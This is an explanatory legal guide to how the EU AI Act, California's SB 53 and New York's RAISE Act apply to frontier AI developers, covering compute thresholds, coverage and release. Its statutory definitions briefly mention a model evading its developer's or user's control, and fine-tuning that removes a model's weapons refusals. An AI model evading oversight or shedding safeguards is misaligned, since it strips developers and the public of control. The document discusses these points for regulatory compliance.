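# Which activities frontier AI laws cover in the EU, California and New York

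## The three laws and what each asks of a developer

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many unrelated tasks, from writing software to summarising medical research. Until 2025, most safety commitments were voluntary. The leading developers had begun to publish policies describing which dangerous abilities they tested for and what they would do if they found one. The European Union, California and New York have since turned versions of that practice into law.

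The EU's rules are in the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024 that covers nearly every kind of AI product and has one chapter on general-purpose models. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both state laws cover only frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In all three places, a large developer should expect to produce a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses the dangers of its models and what it does about them. The laws differ mainly in when in a model's life the duties begin.

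### From training to general release

Suppose a company is building a new model that it hopes to sell worldwide.

Training is the computation that produces the model. A long first run on a very large body of data sets the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. The developer then runs shorter rounds of fine-tuning, which trains the model on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which uses a scoring signal to strengthen the behaviour the developer wants. The developer saves copies of the weights throughout training, and a thief could use a stored copy even if nobody at the company has used it yet.

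Internal use begins when the company starts using the model for its own work, with no outside access. Engineers may write code with it, or automated systems may run it for days on experiments that help develop the next model. Internal use can start with an early copy while training continues, and it usually goes on long after customers have the model.

In outside testing, the company lets a third party examine the model to find out what it can do and how its safeguards fail. The tester might be a specialist evaluation firm or a government institute.

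In a limited release, selected customers or partners get the model for their own work. They may be under contract, and they may get it only a few weeks before everyone else. A general release opens the model to anyone who accepts the terms, through an app, a paid API or a download of the weights. In everyday use, "release" means giving any outsider access, including testers. The legal terms, "deploy" in California and New York and "placing on the market" in the EU, are narrower.

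Not every model goes through all of these stages. A company can skip limited release or keep a model in internal use permanently. It can also train a released model further, and both California and New York require a separate public report for a substantially modified version.

### The EU AI Act

The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and that its parts apply from different dates. The Act's rules on AI models bind the "provider", roughly whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider's basic duties are to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary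 of the training content.

The Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. A systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and it can spread at scale to the products and services built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The definition does not include a casualty figure or a list of weapons or crimes.

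The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

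The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models placed on the market after that date, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). For the first year the Commission had to supervise providers but could not enforce the rules, and it relied on informal cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses.

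The EU amended the Act shortly before those powers began. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a separate part of the Act about particular uses of AI. The National Law Review reports that the provisions on general-purpose models, including the systemic-risk duties, stay on their original timetable.

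The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group provides both (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A frontier developer that offers a chatbot built on its own model therefore has the same supervisor for the chatbot and the model.

### The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines

Article 55 of the Act, which lists the systemic-risk duties, does not explicitly require a safety framework. The framework comes from the safety and security chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework and, for each model, a Model Report on its risks and safeguards.

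The Code is voluntary but has legal effect. Under the Act, a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard for the same duties. A provider that meets such a standard gets a legal presumption of conformity, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. A provider that neither follows an approved code nor meets a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, and the Commission asks non-signatories to report how they intend to comply. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

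The Commission's guidelines on who must do what are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission interprets the Act and will guide its enforcement. A provider that interprets the Act differently can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Most developers will probably treat the guidelines as binding until a court rules otherwise.

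### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text (*California SB 53*, 2025). Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at deployment, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it, add summaries of their risk assessments to the transparency report, and regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

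"Catastrophic risk" is the term on which most of these duties turn, and New York uses the same definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. "Work" here stands for four activities that the statute names: development, storage, use and deployment. The incident must also involve the model in one of these kinds of conduct:

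- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property loss.

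The state and EU definitions overlap, but each can cover cases the other does not. An effect on fundamental rights can be a systemic risk in the EU even if nobody dies, but it would not meet the California test. California also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so thousands of small AI-assisted frauds that together cost victims a billion dollars would not obviously qualify there, although harm that spreads at scale is close to the centre of the EU definition.

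SB 53 sets no safety standard, so a developer chooses its own danger thresholds and mitigations and explains them publicly. If a large developer then breaks its own framework, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. A developer may not retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

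### New York's RAISE Act

Much of the commentary on the RAISE Act describes a text that New York has since replaced. The legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the article of state law that the 2025 bill added and replaces it with a new one, which applies from 1 January 2027.

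New York's rewrite of its frontier AI law removed the strictest parts of the 2025 text, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The 2025 text barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", required an annual independent audit, and protected employees who raised safety concerns. The new version replaces these provisions with California's framework, transparency report and definition of catastrophic risk, copied almost word for word.

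Some differences from California remain, and most of them make New York the more demanding of the two:

- Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, against 15 days in California.
- Large developers must file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs.
- That regulator, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, can make rules, including further reporting requirements. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power.

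New York's Attorney General enforces the main duties through civil penalties, and the new office can itself penalise a missing or false disclosure statement. New York is clearly weaker only on whistleblowing, where it now has no frontier-specific protection.

Neither California nor New York gives an official the power to block or recall a model on safety grounds, but the European Commission has something close to that power.

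### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law in the United States, and SB 53 expressly does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting SB 53.

In March 2026, the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). After the November midterm elections, Smith (2026),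 writing with Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treated a federal standard as only a possibility and expected the patchwork of state laws to continue.

A court could also strike down a state law. Cooley's lawyers wrote in spring 2026 that both laws remain in force until Congress or a court acts. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described California and New York as governing frontier models, alongside Illinois, which has enacted its own law. A developer should still check for new litigation before relying on this, since a ruling could change which laws are in force.

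### Why the starting points differ

The AI Act is one of the EU's product laws. Like the omnibus that amended it, the Act is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that goods and services can move freely between member states. The Act also uses the vocabulary of product law, such as importers, distributors, conformity assessments and recalls. Product law covers the condition of a product when it reaches the market, and other rules mostly cover what happens before then. The Act therefore excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

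The exclusion has limits. Once a company is the provider of a systemic-risk model, Article 55 requires it to assess risks that may stem from the model's development as well as from its sale and use. Placing the model on the market triggers this duty, which can then cover earlier events.

California and New York based their laws on developers' own safety practices. California's legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and that the government and the public needed timely and accurate information. That finding gives no particular reason to limit the law to models that are sold. A person becomes a frontier developer by starting to train a frontier model, and a large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. So a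 large developer that trains a frontier model in San Francisco and uses it only to write the company's own code must still cover that model in its SB 53 framework.

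## Checking whether a developer and a model are covered

Whether a developer has duties under these laws depends on how much computing went into the model, who trained it, and what connects it to the EU, California or New York. Checking compute first saves time. A model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer creates no duties in California or New York, so its developer doesn't need to check its revenue or its connection to either state.

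| | EU systemic-risk duties | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate smaller models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developer | Any provider, whatever its revenue | Anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California |
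| Territory | Model placed on the Union market | No territorial clause in the definitions or duties | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |

### Counting the compute

All three laws measure training in operations, the arithmetic steps that chips perform. According to the European Commission, a model that used more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, is normally a general-purpose model, which brings basic duties on documentation and copyright. Above 10^25 operations, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The threshold in California and New York is 10^26, so the developer of a model between 10^25 and 10^26 can have the EU's heaviest duties but none under the two state laws.

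Both state laws add up the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 operations for pretraining, the long first run, and then 3×10^25 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1×10^26 makes this a frontier model, although neither stage would have done so alone.

A model can also exceed the compute threshold after release. If the developer sells the model after 8×10^25 operations of training and does the remaining 3×10^25 six months later, the new version is a frontier model. The law probably still doesn't cover the old version, because the definition refers to the compute a model "was trained" with. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of pretraining, because the definition of a frontier developer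 includes compute a person "intends to use".

The EU threshold is cumulative too. The same model would have passed 10^25 an eighth of the way through pretraining. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives two ways to count, a hardware-based approach that uses the chips and how long they ran, and an architecture-based approach that uses the model's design. The state statutes don't prescribe a method. New York's regulator could set one by rule. Until it does, a developer close to 10^26 would be wise to record how it counted.

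The thresholds may change. The Commission must adjust the EU threshold when technology requires it, and in February 2026 reviewing it was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. According to the text AGORA reproduces, the department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Outsiders mostly cannot verify this today, since the developer holds the records of its own training runs. The department only makes recommendations, so any change would need a new statute.

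The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it lacks such capabilities. Neither state law gives an official a comparable power to add a smaller model or exempt a larger one.

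### When a company modifies another company's model

Many companies start from a model that somebody else trained, often by downloading its weights and fine-tuning them on their own data. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 operations. A law firm that uses 10^21 operations to adapt the model to contract work is far below that threshold.

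The modifier may not know how much compute went into the original, since developers often keep the figure private. If the modifier cannot reasonably know or estimate it, the guidelines provide fallback thresholds, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these as one-third of 10^25 operations if the original has systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The fallback can be stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original took 3×10^25 operations to train, the fallback is about 3.3×10^24, a third of what the ordinary rule would allow, so a company planning a large modification has good reason to ask the original developer for the number.

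Anyone who becomes the provider of a general-purpose model without systemic risk by modifying it has to document only their own changes and the data they added. The Future of Life Institute notes that this limit does not apply to models with systemic risk, so anyone who becomes the provider of one by modifying it takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

The one-third figure is a shortcut for a vaguer test. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider by making a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission assesses case by case. Compute is a poor measure of systemic risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons could raise that risk a good deal while using a tiny fraction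 of the one-third threshold. The Commission's summary nevertheless mentions only the compute criterion and describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional. A company that deliberately removes safeguards should not rely on the compute figure alone.

California and New York have no one-third rule, and their definitions leave a gap. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and adds 2×10^25 of its own. The combined total of 1.1×10^26 seems to make the result a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, compute above the threshold to train the model. On the most natural reading, the model has no frontier developer, because neither company used that much. A regulator could answer that the law expressly counts the original run, and that its compute should be attributed to whoever finishes the training. No rule settles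 this yet.

A company that only hosts someone else's model, or builds a product on it without training it further, is not a frontier developer under California or New York law.

### Who counts as the developer

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it expects to take past 10^26 operations, even if the model doesn't work yet. A smaller company has few duties at that stage. A company that later abandons the run probably remains a frontier developer, since the words "initiated" and "intends" would otherwise add little to the definition.

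Three details of the $500 million revenue test, which adds the framework duty, are easy to miss:

- Revenue includes that of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a parent with it. A small lab can become large overnight if a big company buys it, while a minority investor without control adds nothing.
- The statutes do not limit the figure to income from AI. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would count its grocery sales.
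- The relevant year is the preceding calendar year. A lab that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028, and the definition has no grace period for writing the framework.

Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions but sold almost nothing falls below the revenue threshold. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a well-funded start-up at the frontier also benefits. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and might need further legislation.

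New York adopted the same definitions after Governor Hochul objected in a memorandum that the original bill put broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York also added exemptions that California's definitions lack. Its law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models, or to Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to the state's research institutions. Because the university exemption covers only academic research, a university that sold access to a frontier model could not rely on it for the sales. New York's definition of a person also excludes government bodies.

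EU law has no revenue test, so a company of any size can be a provider, whether or not it charges for its model. A company that pays a contractor to train a model and then sells it under its own brand is the provider. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

### What connects a model to each place

EU coverage depends on where a developer makes its model available. A company in Seoul that sells access to a model through an API, a software connection for other programs, places the model on the Union market when it first makes it available there, and it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU beforehand. If another company sells a product in Europe that contains the model, the original developer generally keeps the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded the Union market, according to PPC Land's *EU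 clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer that wants to stay out of Europe should put the exclusion in its licence, because simply not selling there may not be enough.

New York's clause is broader in one respect. Section 1425 of the RAISE Act covers a frontier model if any part of its development, deployment or operation takes place in the state, even without a sale. A research team in Manhattan that designs training runs for a data centre in Texas is probably developing the model partly in New York. The law does not define "operating", so it is unclear whether a model operates where the chips are, where the user is, or both. If the user's location is enough, a single employee using the company's unreleased model from home in New York would bring the model within the law. Large developers with any staff in the state will find it easier to assume that the law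 applies than to test its limits.

SB 53 has no similar clause in its definitions or in the sections that impose its duties. Read literally, it treats anyone who trains a frontier model anywhere as a frontier developer. California courts generally presume that a state statute does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended it to, so a court would probably require some connection to California, such as an office, a training run or customers there. It is unclear how much connection would be enough. A company with its headquarters in San Francisco and its data centres in another state seems to have a weak argument that SB 53 does not apply, since it makes its decisions about training and safety in California.

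Some critics think states should not regulate frontier training at all. An essay on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation compares such regulation with California's rules on pig pens. Farmers can build separate pens for pork they sell to Californians, but a lab cannot afford to train one model for California and another for everyone else, so one state's rules affect the model that the whole country gets. This argument is stronger against a law that dictates how to train a model than against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which set no safety standard of their own. Under those laws, a developer can publish one framework for every state without training a second model.

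### Two duties that can arise before release

A developer that waits until launch to check whether these laws apply may already have missed a deadline. The EU's two-week notification period can begin as soon as it becomes known that a model will pass 10^25 operations. Developers budget compute before a large run, so this can happen before training starts.

The duty to notify falls on providers, but a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which may happen after notice is due. In describing the duty, the Commission refers to models "to be placed on the EU market", which suggests that it expects notice from a developer that plans to sell in Europe. It is less clear whether a company that is still undecided must notify. If the company decides halfway through training to sell in Europe, the safe course is to notify at once.

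A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong in its case can include its arguments in the notification, but the systemic-risk duties still apply while the Commission considers them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that paused its safety work while waiting could be in breach for the whole period.

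New York's early duty is closer to a licence condition. Under section 1428, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Either training or internal use triggers the duty. The regulator does not assess the model's safety before accepting the filing, and the section gives it no power to refuse a filing on safety grounds.

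The statement must give the developer's names and addresses, its owners and three levels of contact person. A privately held developer lists everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or has held one in the past five years. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50% or more, so it will often have no owners to list. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. The regulator publishes the list of filers without their contact details.

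The portal for these filings opened on 10 November 2026. The Department of Financial Services runs it through its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. A state spokesperson would not detail what action New York might take against a company that fails to register.

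Under the statute, DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or false, plus any unpaid costs, after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 over a year, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. If a large developer fails to transmit a document that the law requires, which appears to include the disclosure statement, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A new unit in the Attorney General's office will lead enforcement, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

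### Three worked cases

Suppose a company trains a model with 3×10^25 operations and sells it in Europe and the United States. The model is at three times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties unless it persuades the Commission otherwise. Neither California nor New York treats it as a frontier model, even if the company earns $50 billion a year. The company should keep a running total of training operations, because more than 7×10^25 further operations would make the next version a frontier model. If the company already has another model above 10^26, that model makes it a frontier developer, but its state framework need not cover the smaller one.

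A second company has $200 million in revenue, no affiliates and a model trained with 2×10^26 operations. It is a frontier developer in California, and will be one in New York from January 2027 if the model has a connection to that state. It must publish a basic transparency report when it deploys the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It needs no framework under state law and no New York disclosure statement. New York's civil penalties for breaking the main duties apply only to large frontier developers, so the company faces little threat of penalties there. If it sells the same model in Europe, it owes every systemic-risk duty regardless of its revenue. The company could easily overlook EU law because the two state laws require much less of it.

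The last case is a developer in Japan that trains a 2×10^26 model there and uses it only there, with no staff, customers or servers in the EU, California or New York. Section 1425 keeps the model outside New York's law. The EU duties do not apply either, provided that the company does not place the model on the Union market, which needs careful checking for some kinds of internal use. Only the text of SB 53 leaves any doubt, and a California court would be unlikely to apply it to a company with no link to the state. Hiring an engineer in Brooklyn might be enough to bring the model under New York's law, and if the company published the weights for anyone to download, it would be hard to argue that the model was unavailable in any of the three places.

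## Deciding when a model has been released

A covered developer can trigger release duties in the EU, California and New York by giving a single customer access to a model, but some outside access triggers none. In California and New York, the public transparency report is due when the developer "deploys" a frontier model. In the EU, a developer becomes a model's provider by "placing it on the market", and under the Code of Practice the AI Office should have the Model Report by then. An ordinary worldwide launch meets both definitions, but previews, outside testing and upgrades often meet only one or neither.

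### What each definition requires

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act define deployment in the same words. A developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. Access does not count if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

Article 3(9) of the EU AI Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available on the Union market for the first time. Article 3(10) defines "making available" as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

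| | "Deploy" in California and New York | "Placing on the market" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Any third party; one is enough | Anyone who receives the model for distribution or use on the Union market |
| Purpose | Use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but not mainly developing or evaluating the model | Distribution or use, with no express exception for testing |
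| Setting | Commercial or not | A commercial activity, paid or free |
| Place | Anywhere, though New York's law also needs a connection to the state | The Union market |
| Later versions | A substantially modified version needs a new report | The provider's later versions count as the same model |

Neither California nor New York defines "third party". The term covers customers but not employees, and it is less clear whether it covers a sister company. Both statutes define affiliates only to add up revenue, so a lab that gives an unreleased model to another company in its group, for use in that company's own products, may have deployed it. The safer course is to publish the report.

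The EU's commercial condition probably excludes few frontier developers. On a natural reading, a lab that sells AI is still acting commercially when it gives one model away. A university that shares a model purely for science has a better argument that it is not acting commercially. State law has no such condition, so a company that gives a charity free access to a frontier model for the charity's own work has deployed it.

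### Ordinary launches

The European Commission gives nine examples of market placement in its guidelines. One is a kind of internal use. In the other eight, an outsider gets the model in one of these ways:

- **Remote access.** The developer offers the model through an API or a cloud computing service, and the customer never holds the weights.
- **A finished product.** The developer builds the model into a chatbot on a website or into a mobile app.
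- **A copy.** The developer puts the model in a software library, uploads it to a public repository, hands over a physical copy or copies it onto a customer's own machines.

All eight examples would normally count as deployment in California and New York because a third party can use the model. The last example is the most relevant to small releases because it involves one customer and no public offer.

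Each example refers to the Union or European market, so an API open only to customers in the United States is not on the list, however many customers it has. The Commission's draft did not refer to that market consistently, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

A customer can still bring the model to the Union market. Suppose a developer licenses a model to a company in Texas, which builds it into customer-service software and later sells that software in Spain. In the Commission's view, the model enters the Union market on the day the software does, so the developer's Model Report is due by then. If the developer has clearly excluded the Union market, the Texas company becomes the model's provider instead. A developer that doesn't want to exclude that market should at least require its customers to give notice before they launch there.

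### Outside evaluators

A firm that tests an unreleased model for dangerous abilities is a third party using the model, but California and New York don't count this access as deployment because its primary purpose is evaluation. The word "primary" allows side benefits, such as a research paper on the results. If the developer lets the firm keep using the model afterwards to write its own software, the purpose has changed and the developer has probably deployed the model.

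The exception covers an outsider's work only on the model it receives. Suppose a lab lends its unreleased model A to a testing firm, which uses A to grade answers from model B. On a literal reading, the lab has deployed A, because the firm is not evaluating A. The lab can avoid the question by running the grading itself.

The EU definition has no exception for evaluators, but testing before launch probably does not place a model on the market, because the tester provides a service to the developer and the Act excludes testing and development before market placement.

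The Code's timetable supports the reading that giving outside evaluators access to a model does not place it on the market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to include available reports from outside evaluators in the Model Report and to explain whether those evaluators influenced the decision to proceed. Signatories must normally give the AI Office this report by the time they place the model on the market. If giving evaluators access counted as placement, the report would normally be due before the evaluators had started work.

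### Contractors who help train the model

The state exception also covers access for developing the model. A developer can therefore let a contractor's staff rate the model's answers, or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, without publishing a transparency report. This access is also unlikely to trigger EU duties, even if the raters work in Poland, because the contractor is selling labour to the developer rather than receiving a product.

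State law is less clear if the contractor uses one model to write training examples for its successor, because the contractor is then developing the successor, not the model it has access to. The developer could argue that a contractor working under its direction is part of its own operation, not a third party. The statutes do not settle this, so a contract barring every other use of the model would help.

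### A preview for a few partners

Neither California nor New York exempts small or confidential releases. Once a partner gets a frontier model for its own work, the developer has deployed the model and must publish the report, even if the public won't get access for months.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had far-reaching hacking abilities and gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies instead of launching the model publicly (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). The group, which included Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase, was to fix software vulnerabilities before a wider release.

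Whether the Mythos preview counted as deployment in California depends on the partners' purpose, assuming that Mythos took more than 10^26 operations to train. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes the partner programme, Project Glasswing, as a way for key organisations to test what Mythos can do. If that was the main purpose, the evaluation exception might apply. But a bank that uses a model to repair its own systems gets the ordinary benefit of using it, so the preview is better read as deployment. New York's law had not yet taken effect, but from January 2027 it would probably cover a similar preview for a bank in Manhattan too.

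A preview confined to the United States does not place the model on the EU market. Selling software in Europe that was repaired using the model doesn't change that, because the software does not contain the model. A multinational partner is a bigger risk, because if its engineers in Munich can log in, the developer has arguably supplied the model for use in the Union. The contract should therefore limit access by location as well as by company.

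### What the Commission said about Mythos

On 17 April 2026 the Commission said Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic's commitment to the Code of Practice obliged it to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

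Regnier's argument depends on Anthropic having signed the Code. The Code gives it some support, since signatories are supposed to write their frameworks with the models they are developing or using in mind, as well as those on the market. But a developer that had not signed the Code and kept a model out of Europe could argue that it was not that model's provider.

Schaefer reports that by May the Commission had spent weeks seeking access to Mythos and had met the company four or five times. OpenAI was sharing its ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber model with the AI Office. Regnier said the Commission would, if needed, make sure it got access to Mythos once its enforcement powers began in August (quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

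Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reports that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament that fines could reach 3% of worldwide turnover and that, in extreme cases, the Commission could limit a model's availability in Europe. Limiting availability puts little pressure on a developer that is already withholding the model. The power to inspect a model is more useful, but a developer could resist inspection by arguing that it is not the provider of a model it has never placed on the market.

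Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says* reports that in June Anthropic said it would disable its most advanced models for all users, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. The Commission responded that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Disabling a model does not undo its earlier placement on the market, so the developer would still owe any Model Report already due.

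The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). The agency was testing the model (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), and testing what a model can do looks like evaluation. If ENISA later used Mythos to find flaws in European systems, its use would resemble the American partners', and Anthropic would have a weaker case that the model was not on the Union market. The press reports don't include the Commission's view on this. A cautious developer would give the AI Office the Model Report before such an agency begins using the model.

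### Open weights

Publishing a frontier model's weights is deployment in both California and New York, because anyone who downloads them can use, change and copy the model. A research-only licence does not bring the release within the evaluation exception, because the developer has made the model available to everyone, even if some people download it to evaluate it.

The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include first uploading it to a public repository for direct download on the Union market. A developer might try to exclude the EU through the licence. The Commission accepts a clear exclusion when a developer supplies a model to another company outside the EU, but it might not accept one if people in the EU can still download the model. A developer that wants the exclusion to hold should also block downloads from the EU.

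Publishing weights is also hard to reverse. A developer can shut down an API if it finds a dangerous ability after launch, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission can order a withdrawal, but that would not retrieve those copies either, so the risk assessment before release matters more for open-weight models.

### Later versions of a released model

Neither state defines when a model becomes a "substantially modified version" that needs a new transparency report. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides this, and must then follow its own test. A smaller developer has no framework and must judge each case.

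In the EU, a model's release date depends on what counts as one model. The Commission treats a model as beginning with its large pretraining run and counts everything the provider does to it afterwards as part of the same model. If a developer first sells a model in Europe in February and an improved version of it in August, it has placed one model on the market, in February. A new large pretraining run creates a new model, which needs its own notification and Model Report.

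Under the Code, the developer must update the Model Report for the August version if its justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. This can happen because of further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, or a serious incident. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that has this effect and offers the new version in Europe, it must first update the report and complete a full risk assessment. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

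Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will place a more capable model on the market within a month, or if the model meets the Code's test for being as safe as a reference model.

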